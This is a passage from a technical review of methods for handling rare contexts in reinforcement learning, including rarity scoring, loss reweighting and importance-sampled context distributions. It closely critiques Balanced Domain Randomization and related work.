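Clustering can fail on the original example even with the right number of clusters. The common k-means algorithm searches for centres that minimise the total squared distance to the embeddings. Giving the small cluster its own centre lowers that total by at most about 250, while splitting a large cluster in half lowers it by about 315. With three centres, minimising the total therefore means splitting a common context instead of isolating the rare one.

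### What distance from the mean can detect

Mahalanobis distance works better when the rare context lies away from the rest of the data. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) analysed this case for scores based on D², the squared Mahalanobis distance. These scores detect such a context even when it forms a compact cluster, because they measure distance from the bulk of the data and ignore local density.

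For the same reason, the score is a poor measure of frequency and can miss contexts that are rarely sampled but otherwise ordinary. For example, if a rare context lies five standard deviations from a common one along a single axis and makes up 1% of the data, its average D² by their formulas is 25 times that of the common context. Making the context even rarer raises this ratio to at most 26.

Dimensions that don't separate the contexts dilute the score. Adding nine axes on which the two contexts look the same, for a total of ten as in the KAIST embedding, lowers the ratio from 25 to 3. Saxena and Scheinker simulated data with 20 axes, one of which separated the rare cluster. The cluster's share of the total score was 33 times its share of the data when they scored only that axis, but 2.6 times when they scored all 20.

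Their remedy is to score the column with the heaviest tails, measured by excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. In their simulations, this found the right column without labels whenever the rare cluster held less than 10% of the data. It would not help with the three clusters above, because the horizontal coordinate has an excess kurtosis of −1.8 and the vertical one 0. The rule would therefore choose the vertical coordinate, which contains no information about the context.

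Some rare situations don't show up in any single step. Saxena and Scheinker simulated an arm that pushes a disk to a goal, with 950 episodes where the path was clear and 35 where the disk had to go around an obstacle. Each position looked normal by itself, and an episode was rare because of where the goal lay relative to the disk and the obstacle. Scores for single steps barely favoured the obstacle episodes. They then cut the data into windows of 24 steps, described each window by five numbers relating the disk to its goal, and computed the Mahalanobis score from those numbers. Obstacle episodes supplied 6.9% of all steps but about 37% of those in the highest-scoring tenth. Replaying that tenth more often raised success on the obstacle task from 49% to 69%. People who understood the task chose the five numbers, and a learned encoder would have to discover something similar by itself.

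### When the encoder merges contexts

A rarity score can't recover a difference that the encoder has thrown away. An encoder trained on average loss has a weak incentive to keep rare contexts apart. Suppose it gives ice and wet floor the same embedding, and the correct predictions for the next state differ by δ. The best shared prediction then raises the average squared error by:

[ 0.01 · 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) ] · δ² = 0.009 · δ²

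If each floor made up half of the data, the increase would be 0.25 · δ². A penalty on stored information, like Han and Feng's, could easily outweigh the smaller increase.

Experiments support part of this argument. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) controlled how unevenly different physical rules appeared in the training data of prediction models, and found that the models were biased towards the common rule. Those models predict physical motion and don't feed a policy, so applying the finding to a context encoder is an inference.

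Theory also shows that rare classes can merge with each other. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) found that a classifier's outputs for several rare classes can become indistinguishable once the imbalance passes a certain ratio, and *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves a similar result for contrastive training. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) puts the ratio above 1,000 for classifiers with small weight decay, and finds no merging at any finite ratio without weight decay. None of this work involves reinforcement learning. A detector might still work after such merging, since the combined cluster could lie far from the common contexts, though it would look less rare than its parts.

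Merging contexts in the embedding sometimes helps the policy. Benad and colleagues' best agent had embeddings that carried less information about the context than those of weaker versions. On a task where mass varied and the motor was sometimes reversed, its embeddings for different masses overlapped more, but those for the two motor directions stayed separate. The overlap did not reduce returns, but a rarity score based on these embeddings would still miss an unusual mass. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in an encoder trained with varying mass and fixed joint damping. It later placed unfamiliar damping values in an orderly sequence, apparently because stiff joints and heavy limbs both resist motion.

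### Behaviour mistaken for context

The encoder sees the agent's actions as well as their effects, so an embedding can reflect what the agent did. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of information:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; r, s′ | s, a) + I(Z; s, a)

I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another, and X is the experience the encoder receives. The first term on the right is the information the embedding Z contains about rewards r and next states s′, given the states s and actions a, and it depends on the environment. The second term is the information Z contains about the states visited and actions chosen, which depends partly on the policy.

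Zhao, Zhou and Liu (2023) demonstrated the problem in *On Context Distribution Shift in Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta RL*, using a simulated point robot that had to infer its goal from recorded experience. When that experience came from policies unlike those that produced the training data, the embeddings changed and performance dropped sharply, although the goals were the same. *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same kind of overfitting and reduces it by training the encoder to encode less information about how the data-collecting policy chose its actions.

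These demonstrations use fixed datasets. An agent that learns from its own experience probably has the problem too, because its policy changes throughout training. If a robot stumbles on a dry floor and recovers, the detector could score that experience as rare because the robot moved unusually.

### Early steps and a moving encoder

At the start of an episode, an agent may have no evidence of its context. A robot that hasn't moved yet has the same history on ice as on a dry floor. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) studied how evidence builds up in a task where one of four hidden corners attracts a moving point. They measured how much knowing the corner improves a prediction of the next step from the point's current position and velocity. Just after a reset to zero velocity, the improvement was about 1.0 nat (1.4 bits). Averaged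 over ordinary 50-step episodes, the improvement was 0.11 nats, because the point's position and velocity had come to reveal the corner.

This probably limits a rarity score in two ways, which Smirnov and colleagues did not test. Early steps in a rare context will look like early steps in any other context, so the score will miss them. Later, the current state may reveal so much that encoding the context in z would barely improve one-step prediction. An encoder trained on that task could then produce an ordinary-looking embedding even though the agent has enough evidence to identify the context. Han and Feng allow for the early uncertainty by making the policy more cautious until the estimate of the context becomes reliable.

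Rarity scores also drift as the encoder learns. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists shifting representations as an open problem in training, but the effect on rarity scores is again an inference. With the KAIST update rule, the running estimate of a mean embedding that moves steadily in one direction lags 19 updates behind. If the mean moves by 0.05 standard deviations per update, the estimate lags by almost a full standard deviation. Common embeddings then look more unusual than they are, and a rare cluster on the side the mean is moving away from looks less unusual. After a uniform stretch or rotation of all embeddings, Mahalanobis distances return to their old values once the estimates catch up.

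Zhao, Zhou and Liu remove this drift by freezing the encoder before policy training, but the encoder then can't adapt to contexts that appear later. Saxena and Scheinker compute their scores from the stored data, without a learned encoder.

In a simulator, an engineer can check a detector before relying on it by comparing its scores with the true contexts. In the arm experiment, the highest-scoring tenth of steps contained roughly half of all steps from the obstacle episodes, but nearly two thirds of the steps in that tenth came from ordinary episodes.

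## Weighting the training loss by rarity

Training can use a rarity score to give unusual experience a larger loss weight. The loss is the quantity that training is designed to reduce, so a step of experience with a larger weight moves the network's parameters further. *Balanced Domain Randomization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method of this kind, built on the context encoder of the KAIST pendulum agent. The method changes only how much the stored experience influences training. The simulator still draws all contexts equally often, and the agent collects no extra episodes.

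### From a batch of experience to an update

The agent learns with TD3, which keeps past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches of them. A transition consists of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. TD3 trains two critics, which are networks that predict the return from a state and an action, and a policy that learns to choose actions the critics rate highly. One update of Balanced Domain Randomization works as follows:

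1. The program draws a batch of transitions, each stored with the five state-action pairs that preceded it.
2. The encoder turns each history into an embedding, and the program computes the embedding's Mahalanobis distance D from the running mean of all embeddings.
3. A softmax over the batch turns the distances into weights.
4. The program mixes these weights with the ordinary loss, in a proportion set by β.
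5. TD3 updates its networks on the mixed loss.

In symbols, with ℓ(i) as the ordinary loss of transition i:

w(i) = exp(D(i)) / Σ exp(D(j)), summed over all transitions j in the batch

Loss = Σ [ β · w(i) + (1 − β) ] · ℓ(i), summed over the batch

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 leaves only the softmax weights. The KAIST researchers used β = 0.5. A transition's softmax weight grows exponentially with distance, so one extra unit of distance multiplies it by 2.7.

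For a critic, ℓ is the squared difference between its prediction and a target. The target is the reward plus the discounted return from the next state, using the lower of the two critics' predictions. For the policy, ℓ is the negative of a critic's predicted return for the policy's action. An implementation should treat w as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise the encoder can lower the loss by moving the embeddings of badly predicted transitions towards the mean, which makes them look common without improving any prediction.

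### Two parts on different scales

The printed formula adds two terms of very different size. In a batch of B transitions, the softmax weights sum to 1, while the weights in the ordinary term sum to B because each transition has a weight of 1.

A batch of 256 transitions, a common size for TD3, might contain three from a rare context at distance 6 and 253 at distance 3.1, which is about the average distance for ten numbers with a Gaussian distribution. The softmax gives the three rare transitions 17.7% of its weight. At β = 0.5, however, the softmax supplies only 0.5 of a total weight of 128.5, so the rare transitions' share of the total rises from 1.17% to 1.24%. Their share would reach only 1.56% even if the softmax gave them all its weight.

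Multiplying the softmax weights by the batch size before mixing puts both parts on the same scale. The rare share is then the average of 17.7% and 1.2%, or about 9%. The actual share would be closer to 8%, because distances also vary among ordinary transitions and the exponential gives more weight to those with larger distances.

The published formula contains no such factor, and the KAIST researchers don't report their batch size. In their main example, pendulums of length 0.1 supply a fifth of all transitions. With a batch of 256 and β = 0.5, the printed formula could not raise their share of the weight above 20.3%, whatever the distances. A change that small seems unlikely to improve the policy noticeably, so the code may well rescale the weights. Anyone reproducing the method should check the released code for this factor first.

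A related problem is that the weighting, as printed, shrinks the overall loss. The average weight of a transition falls from 1 at β = 0 to about 0.5 at β = 0.5 and 0.004 at β = 1. TD3 implementations usually use Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so scaling the loss by a constant has little effect. With plain gradient descent, it would act like a much lower learning rate.

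Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *RedLight-VLA*, avoid the same problem in a driving policy that imitates recorded human trips. They give up to 15 times the normal weight to rare manoeuvres such as hard braking or pulling away from a stop, and then rescale the weights in each batch:

w(i, rescaled) = w(i) · B / Σ w(j), summed over the batch

The average weight is then always 1. Otherwise, as Sudhakar and colleagues point out, the loss would grow with the weights, and every other loss term would need retuning. Applying this formula to the final weights of Balanced Domain Randomization would correct the size of the loss. But the formula multiplies every weight in the batch by the same number, so the rare share would stay at 1.24% unless it was corrected before the mixing.

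The distance formula needs the same check, because its square root is easy to leave out. Without it, the gap between rare and ordinary transitions in the example would grow from 2.9 to 26.4, and each rare transition would get about 290 billion times the softmax weight of an ordinary one. After rescaling, the three rare transitions would hold just over half of the total weight. In batches without a rare context, a few odd histories from common contexts could take most of the softmax weight. With ten Gaussian numbers, D² has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a transition one standard deviation above the average gets roughly 90 times the weight of an average one.

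### Results on three tasks

The KAIST researchers compared their method with uniform domain randomization, which gives all transitions equal weight, and on two tasks with automatic domain randomization. The automatic method starts from a single environment and gradually widens the range of contexts during training. Each task had 25 contexts. The pendulum varied in mass and length, and a two-legged walker varied in gravity and friction. In the third task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and its mass and moment of inertia varied. The tests ran 100 episodes in each context:

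| Task and measure | Uniform | Automatic | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, lowest context mean | −1263.97 | −1312.10 | −1199.37 |
| Pendulum, worst 10% of episodes | −1221.57 | −1332.14 | −1132.30 |
| Pendulum, overall mean | −392.70 | −569.46 | −379.14 |
| Walker, lowest context mean | 539.62 | 224.65 | 673.49 |
| Walker, worst 10% of episodes | 516.80 | 220.40 | 638.59 |
| Walker, overall mean | 878.21 | 560.88 | 885.18 |
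| Navigation, lowest context mean | 0.12 | | 0.72 |
| Navigation, worst 10% of episodes | −1.82 | | −0.35 |
| Navigation, overall mean | 2.81 | | 9.88 |
| Navigation, highest mean cost | 109.97 | | 82.09 |
| Navigation, cost in worst 10% of episodes | 484.53 | | 317.56 |
| Navigation, overall mean cost | 61.62 | | 55.69 |

Cost is the total penalty for entering hazards, so lower is better. On every measure in the table, the balanced policy did best.

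The walker improved most clearly. Its lowest context mean rose by 25%, and its overall mean rose slightly. The pendulum's lowest context mean improved by only 5%, and with a return of −1199 it is still far from solving its worst context.

The gains on both tasks came mainly from the contexts the method was meant to help. The average return in the five contexts with the lowest gravity rose from 685 to 763, while the average in the other 20, calculated from the overall means, fell from about 926 to 916. For the pendulum, the average at length 0.1 improved by about 100 points, while the average in the other 20 contexts worsened by about 8. Reweighting should produce this kind of tradeoff, with a small loss in common contexts and a larger gain in rare ones. The researchers also found that their method gave the highest weights to short pendulums and low gravity. This pattern is the best evidence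 that the weights had the intended effect.

The comparison with automatic randomization is less informative. That method did much worse than uniform sampling on both tasks, including on the overall mean. Training may have ended before its range widened to all 25 contexts, which would make the policy do badly in the outer ones, but the researchers do not report how long training lasted. They also did not compare their method with simpler ways of emphasising hard contexts.

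### The navigation task

The KAIST researchers describe the rise in the lowest navigation return as a 500% improvement. The return rose by 0.6 points, from 0.12 with the uniform policy to 0.72, and the percentage is large only because the starting value is close to zero.

The overall mean rose by 7 points, so nearly all of the improvement came outside the worst context. This is not the result to expect from moving weight from common contexts to rare ones. The uniform run may have learned the task poorly in general, in which case a second run with the same settings might have closed much of the gap.

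In the worst tenth of episodes, the mean cost fell from 485 to 318, but the overall mean fell only from 62 to 56. The mean cost in the remaining 90% of episodes must therefore have risen, from about 15 to about 27. An operator who fears long stays in a hazard might accept that exchange, but it is a considerable increase in risk for the typical episode. The three reported cost measures all improved, so they don't show this increase.

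### Spread and repeated runs

The number of training runs behind these results is unknown, and two runs of the same reinforcement-learning method can differ a lot. The paper's table of returns gives a ± value next to each overall mean but no explanation of what it measures.

The reported value of 16.96 for the uniform policy in the navigation task cannot be the standard deviation of cost over episodes. For any set of numbers, the mean of the most extreme 10% is at most three standard deviations from the overall mean. The policy's worst 10% of episodes average 423 points above its mean cost, so the standard deviation over episodes must be at least 141. The reported value is probably the spread between the 25 context means, which would not show how much results might differ in a second training run.

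The same bound gives a rough idea of the sampling error. For the uniform policy, the standard deviation is at least 141, so the mean of 100 episodes in a typical context has a standard error of at least 14. The corresponding figure for the balanced policy is about 9. The 28-point fall in the highest mean cost could easily be due to chance, since it is less than two standard errors of the difference even before allowing for variation between training runs.

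In each task, the policies were trained and tested on the same 25 contexts, so the results show how well they handle contexts seen in training. The researchers expect the method to help in unseen contexts too, but did not test this.

### Varying the mixing weight

The researchers repeated the pendulum and walker experiments with five values of β. The second and third columns below give the rare share of the weight in the earlier example of three rare transitions in a batch of 256:

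| β | Rare share, as printed | Rare share, rescaled | Pendulum, lowest mean | Pendulum, overall | Walker, lowest mean | Walker, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | −1264 | −393 | 540 | 878 |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 5.3% | −1300 | −450 | 668 | 901 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 9.5% | −1199 | −379 | 673 | 885 |
| 0.75 | 1.4% | 13.6% | −1227 | −411 | 455 | 768 |
| 1 | 17.7% | 17.7% | −1387 | −465 | 498 | 852 |

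The KAIST researchers conclude that β = 0.5 gives the best trade-off and that larger values neglect common contexts. The walker results partly support this, since the overall mean is lower at β = 0.75 and 1. The pendulum results don't follow a smooth curve. The lowest mean was worse with a little reweighting than with none, better with twice as much, and worse again with full reweighting.

The printed formula makes these results harder to explain. With a batch of 256 and any β up to 0.75, it could raise the share of the low-gravity contexts from 20% to at most 21%. Yet the walker's lowest mean dropped by 219 points between β = 0.5 and β = 0.75. Either the code rescales the softmax, or training runs with nearly identical weights can differ by more than the 134-point gain the paper reports for the method.

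The choice of β also makes the main comparison too favourable, because the headline results use the best setting from an ablation run on the same contexts as the main test. On each task, two of the four settings with some reweighting had a higher lowest mean than uniform training, and two had a lower one. Only β = 0.5 beat uniform training on the pendulum's overall mean. A user who picks β in advance for a new task will not have these results to guide the choice, and so should expect a smaller gain and perhaps a loss.

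A stronger test would train each method several times and choose β on separate runs. It should also include a policy trained with more weight on contexts labeled as having short pendulums or low gravity, which is easy to do in a simulator. If that policy did just as well, the embedding distances would be useful for finding neglected contexts but not for setting their exact weights. Shuffling the softmax weights within each batch would show whether their connection to rarity matters.

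### Inverse-frequency weights

Researchers have weighted losses for longer in supervised learning, mostly for image classifiers trained on many pictures of common classes and few of rare ones. The simplest rule weights each example's loss by the inverse frequency of its class, which gives every class the same total weight.

The same rule works for contexts that have labels and differ in frequency. It would have no effect on the KAIST pendulum, whose 25 contexts have equal counts.

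Full inverse frequency often works badly when the imbalance is large. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, where the largest class had 50, 100 or 200 times as many examples as the smallest. The average accuracy over three runs was:

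| Weighting | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| Inverse frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Inverse square root | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Class-balanced | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |

The goal was good accuracy on a balanced set of classes, which inverse-frequency weighting is meant to improve, but at the largest imbalance it scored more than 11 points lower than no weighting. The full CIFAR-100 training set has 500 pictures per class, so the rarest class at that imbalance has only two or three. Multiplying their losses by 200 makes the network fit those few pictures very closely without giving it any other examples of the class. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) likewise notes that reweighting in general still depends on the few rare samples collected. Its method therefore freezes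 the network's learned features and rebalances only the final classifier, so that heavy weights on a few pictures cannot distort the features.

This problem is worse for a robot that learns from a fixed log than for an agent that keeps acting in a simulator, because the simulator keeps producing new episodes from the rare context.

### Class-balanced weights

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derive a milder rule from the observation that new examples often resemble old ones. Suppose a class has N distinct examples in total, and each new sample either duplicates one already seen or adds something new. If the samples so far cover E(n − 1) of the N, the next one is a duplicate with probability E(n − 1)/N. The expected coverage after n samples is therefore:

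E(n) = 1 + b · E(n − 1), where b = (N − 1)/N

Starting from E(1) = 1, this adds up to:

E(n) = (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b)

The class-balanced loss divides by E(n) instead of n. When N = 1, b is 0 and every class has an effective number of 1, so all classes get the same weight. As N grows, b approaches 1 and the weighting approaches inverse frequency. Cui and colleagues tune b and use the same value for every class. Their effective number measures how much of a class the data cover and differs from the effective sample size in statistics.

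For the walking robot, suppose training has produced 9,000 episodes on dry floor, 900 on wet floor and 100 on ice. The shares of the total weight are then:

| Weighting | Dry floor | Wet floor | Ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Class-balanced, N = 1,000 | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Inverse square root | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| Inverse frequency | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With N = 1,000, the effective numbers are about 1,000, 594 and 95. The 9,000 dry episodes count as only 1,000 because most of them repeat what earlier ones contained. The 100 ice episodes hardly overlap, so nearly all of them count.

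In reinforcement learning, the rule can count either episodes or steps. If each episode has 1,000 steps, counting steps gives 9 million, 900,000 and 100,000. With N still at 1,000, the effective number is then 1,000 for every floor, so all floors get the same weight. Inverse frequency gives the same shares with either unit. Consecutive steps are much alike, so episodes are probably the better unit for contexts, though N would still need tuning. A changing policy is another complication, because it can produce new experience even in a context with thousands of old episodes.

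The class-balanced rule can also shrink the loss. Cui and colleagues scale the weights to add up to the number of classes, aiming to keep the total loss roughly the same size. For the robot's floors, full inverse-frequency weights scaled this way are 0.03, 0.30 and 2.67. Their average over episodes is only 0.08, because 90% of the episodes get the smallest weight. Rescaling the weights over each batch, as Sudhakar and colleagues do, keeps that average at 1.

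In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the class-balanced loss beat an unweighted loss by two to three points at all three class imbalances. Their own method did better still, reaching 43.1% at an imbalance of 200 to 1. It combines two factors. One gives more weight to classes that appear in fewer batches. The other is roughly the average loss divided by the class's own loss, so a class with twice the average loss gets about half the weight. A worst-case method would instead shift weight towards the classes with the highest loss. Their method's success in balanced image classification is therefore weak evidence that such weighting would raise a policy's lowest return.

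### Rarity compared with other signals

Weighting the loss by rarity assumes that the policy most needs to improve on unusual experience. In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) tested this assumption against two alternatives, using a driving policy trained on recorded trips. The rarity method scored a moment as important if the human driver's acceleration and turning were rare in the data. The second method used disagreement among five simpler models about what to do, and the third used hand-written measures of danger, such as another car on a converging path. Training then drew high-scoring moments more often. In expectation, drawing a moment twice as often has the same effect on the gradient as doubling its loss weight, apart from overall scale.

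With the same learning method but ordinary training, the policy collided in 14% of test scenarios. Weighting the loss by the hand-written measures lowered the rate to 8%, by rare actions to 6.5%, and by disagreement to 5.5%. Every reported rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which would be expected from 200 scenarios rather than the 1,000 the paper describes. If there were 200, the results for rare actions and disagreement differ by two collisions, too few to show which signal works better. The improvement over ordinary training is much larger.

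Scoring whole scenarios instead of single moments worked less well for collisions, with 9% for rare actions and 8.5% for disagreement. This may matter for Balanced Domain Randomization, which also scores individual transitions even though its purpose is to balance contexts. It therefore gives extra weight to an unusual history from a common context and little weight to an ordinary-looking step from a rare one. Averaging the distances over an episode before the softmax would give all its steps the same weight, but the KAIST researchers did not try this.

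Sudhakar and colleagues combined weights that emphasise rare manoeuvres with extra training to recognise traffic lights and stop lines. The driving policy's rate of overshooting the stop line at red lights fell from 7.3% to 6.8%, but its rate of unnecessary stops at green lights rose from 3.2% to 3.9%. The rise probably came from the extra training rather than the weights, since the extra training alone produced a rate of 4.0%.

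### Later work

Balanced Domain Randomization appears to have no published replication or direct successor as of December 2026, but related ideas have appeared in neighbouring problems. *State Diversity Matters in Offline Behavior Distillation* (2025) compresses a large set of recorded behaviour into a small artificial one, and weights the loss by the inverse density of each state. An adjustable exponent lets users choose a milder weighting than full inverse density, or set it to zero for no weighting. Fernandes and colleagues also looked for rare experience without labels, but used rarity to decide what to replay and what to store in the agent's memory.

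Chen, Xu and colleagues found that rare contexts are still a problem. They trained robots on one manipulation task with many examples of some scene layouts and few of others, and success generally declined as the layouts became rarer. Their method, which does not use embedding distances from a context encoder, raised the average success rate by about three percentage points in simulation, to 37.6%, and by about six on real robots, to 34.3%.

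## Sampling rare contexts more often

Loss weighting increases the influence of rare episodes already in the training data. With a simulator, the trainer can also generate new ones by drawing contexts from any distribution q(c) instead of the natural p(c). If the walking robot meets ice in 1% of episodes, changing one setting can raise that share to 50%. A run of 10,000 episodes then contains about 5,000 different episodes on ice. Multiplying the loss on ice episodes by 50 would instead put more weight on the roughly 100 that occur under p(c).

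### With and without importance weights

The trainer must decide whether to correct for the changed frequencies. The correction uses the same importance weights as the earlier failure-rate estimates, here p(c)/q(c), and leaves the average-case objective as it was:

Σ q(c) · [p(c)/q(c)] · J(π, c) = Σ p(c) · J(π, c)

With the weights, only the noise changes. Without them, the objective becomes the average return under q.

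Suppose that a context with p = 0.001 costs 1,000 per episode and every other context costs nothing. The average cost is 1, and the variance of a single naturally drawn episode is:

0.001 · 1,000² − 1² = 999

If the trainer draws the costly context half the time, its weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Each costly episode then counts as 2, and the variance is:

0.5 · 2² − 1² = 1

Suppose a context with a cost of 1,000 occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes, and all other episodes have zero cost. Sampling that context in half of the training episodes, with importance weights to correct for the change, reduces the number of episodes needed to estimate the average cost with a standard error of 0.1 from 99,900 to 100. The context's weight in the objective is still 0.001. A precaution that prevents the cost of 1,000 but adds 10 to every other episode would raise the natural average from 1 to about 10,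 so training with the weights would lead to a policy without it. Training without the weights would lead to a policy that takes the precaution, because it lowers the average cost over the sampled episodes from 500 to 5. Importance weights can therefore help when noise hides a rare context, but not when neglecting that context lowers the natural average cost.

The weights also keep learning slow in rare contexts. In the earlier two-action problem with separate parameters, the common context reached a success rate of 90% after 13 time units and the rare one after 1,330. Sampling both equally often without weights would bring each to 90% after about 27 time units. With weights and exact gradients, the times would stay at 13 and 1,330.

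A trainer can also compromise by replacing p in the weight with an intended distribution r. For example, the robot could spend half its episodes on ice to estimate the gradient there accurately, while a weight of 0.2 limits ice to 10% of the objective.

In the cost example, the best q would draw only the costly context, which would reduce the variance to zero because every episode would count as exactly 1. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) points out that the ideal distribution is usually unavailable because its formula contains the probability being estimated.

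### Events with a known probability

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) uses importance weights for events that occur during an episode regardless of what the agent does, such as a gust of wind. At each step, the event has a known probability ε. The trainer can raise this probability to ε̂ but can't change anything else in the simulator. A step with the event then gets the weight ε/ε̂, and a step without it gets (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂).

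The algorithm estimates how much return to expect from each state under a fixed policy. It also adjusts ε̂ as it learns:

ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

T is the part of the state's value that comes from rare events, and U is the rest. Rare events that contribute more to the value occur more often in the simulator. Upper and lower limits on ε̂ keep steps with and without rare events in the data.

In random test problems with ε = 0.001, each rare event brought a reward of about 10,000. Standard temporal-difference learning ran for 2,300 steps for every step of the new method, enough for a 90% chance of encountering the event at least once. Its errors were still larger. A more realistic test used a telecommunications network in which any broken link cut off some cities. The new method raised the daily probability of a failure from 0.9% to 15.5%, and its estimates settled much faster than standard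 learning's.

The correction is accurate only if the assumed ε is. Frank and colleagues describe nine links that each fail about once in 1,460 days, which would make the daily probability 0.6%, not 0.9%. The discrepancy may be a slip in the text, since the standard method eventually reached the same estimate. But if the assumed rate were that far off, the weights would overstate the effect of failures by almost half. The experiments also evaluate only fixed policies, so they don't show how much the method would improve a policy during training.

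### Finding the settings that matter

Often nobody knows which settings cause the rare failures. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, propose a method called ALOQ that looks for them. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the return for any combination of policy and simulator setting, along with the uncertainty of that prediction. Each round works as follows:

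1. The program averages the predictions over the natural distribution of settings and picks a policy whose average return looks high or is still very uncertain.
2. It picks the setting that would most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average.
3. It runs the simulator with this combination and updates the model.
4. It picks a setting in the same way for the policy that currently looks best, and runs that too.

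ALOQ still optimizes the average because it counts the model's predictions in proportion to p. It therefore needs no importance weights, but it does need p or an estimate of p.

In one test, a robot arm had to reach a target, but some angles of one joint carried a 5% risk of breaking it. Two policy-gradient methods, REINFORCE and TRPO, solved the task without this risk, but with it they settled on poor policies and did not recover within 10,000 simulator runs. They learned from batches of five runs, so even if every run used a risky angle, 77% of batches would contain no breakage.

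In another test, the friction in the joints was unknown and too much torque could break the arm. Paul and colleagues compared three policies on 1,000 draws of the friction:

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes costing 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.8 | 0.2% |
| Same method with randomly drawn settings | 26.0 | 5.5% |
| Best policy for the most likely friction | 28.8 | 4.2% |

ALOQ had slightly fewer very low-cost episodes than the policy for the most likely friction (61% against 67%), but it avoided nearly all the high-cost ones. This improved the average because breakages, though rare, had costs high enough to affect it.

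ALOQ suits small problems. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of simulator runs, so ten times as many runs take about 1,000 times as long. Each of the arm's policies had only three parameters, and in a test with a damaged six-legged robot, ALOQ chose from an archive of existing policies. A neural network with thousands of parameters would need a different method.

### Keeping only the critical moments

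Rare events in traffic are harder to isolate from the uneventful driving around them. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train the cars around a self-driving car to challenge it. They delete every step with no threat of a crash, join up the remaining steps, and pass the final reward back along the shortened sequence.

In one experiment, eight surrounding cars earned a reward whenever the self-driving car crashed. The filter removed 99.3% of steps, including every step of 80.5% of episodes. The surrounding cars learned to cause more crashes when trained on the remaining data, but the same algorithm made no progress on the full data. This result is consistent with Liu and Feng's argument that ordinary samples can obscure the signal from critical ones.

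Estimating the crash rate also requires importance weights. For this purpose, the surrounding cars drive naturally except at selected moments, when one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. In a simulated highway test, crashes occurred in 0.32% of episodes, compared with 0.000016% in natural traffic, so each one counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash. The following numbers of tests were enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

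| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the test tracks, the real car reacted to simulated traffic.

Changing the traffic at only a few moments also limits the noise from the importance weights, which multiply over an episode. If each altered step's weight is independent, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.1, the mean square of the product is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, for 100 altered steps, but only about 1.6 for five. A context drawn once at the start of an episode needs only one weight.

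These speed-ups apply to testing. Feng and colleagues suggest that the near misses from these tests could also help train self-driving cars, but they leave that for future work.

### A curriculum for heavy-tailed contexts

Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-Tailed Task Distributions*, do train a policy on extra rare contexts. Their method, RACGEN, is for distributions in which extreme contexts are individually rare but common as a group. The paper uses the Cauchy distribution, which has a peak like a normal distribution but much heavier tails. About 20% of its draws lie more than three scale units from the centre, whereas only 0.3% of normal draws lie more than three standard deviations away. (The paper puts the Cauchy figure at 65%, which doesn't match the formula.)

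RACGEN draws training contexts from two distributions:

- The primary distribution starts with easy contexts. It moves towards the target distribution in small steps, as long as the policy's expected return stays above a threshold.
- The auxiliary distribution concentrates on contexts from low-return episodes. At first it follows all episodes, then gradually narrows to the worst share α.

RACGEN uses importance weights only to fit these distributions. It trains the policy on both sets of episodes without weights, which shifts the objective towards the harder contexts. Other methods choose contexts only by low return or high regret.

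In the first test, the agent steered a point through a door whose position and width varied. RACGEN had the highest average return of the 11 methods, each trained ten times. When the auxiliary contexts were added to plain sampling, the agent improved quickly at first but soon stopped improving, so practice on hard contexts was not enough without the gradual start. The assumed shape of the distribution also mattered. With normal distributions instead of Cauchy ones, RACGEN did about as well as CURROT, a curriculum method that does not oversample risky contexts.

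The second test was the simulated moon landing with varying gravity and wind. The auxiliary distribution helped even without the primary one, and adding the primary one gave a higher median and fewer very low returns. The gain over plain sampling was small in the hardest contexts and clearer in those of medium difficulty. In the easiest contexts, RACGEN did worse than some of the other methods, probably because it trained on fewer episodes there.

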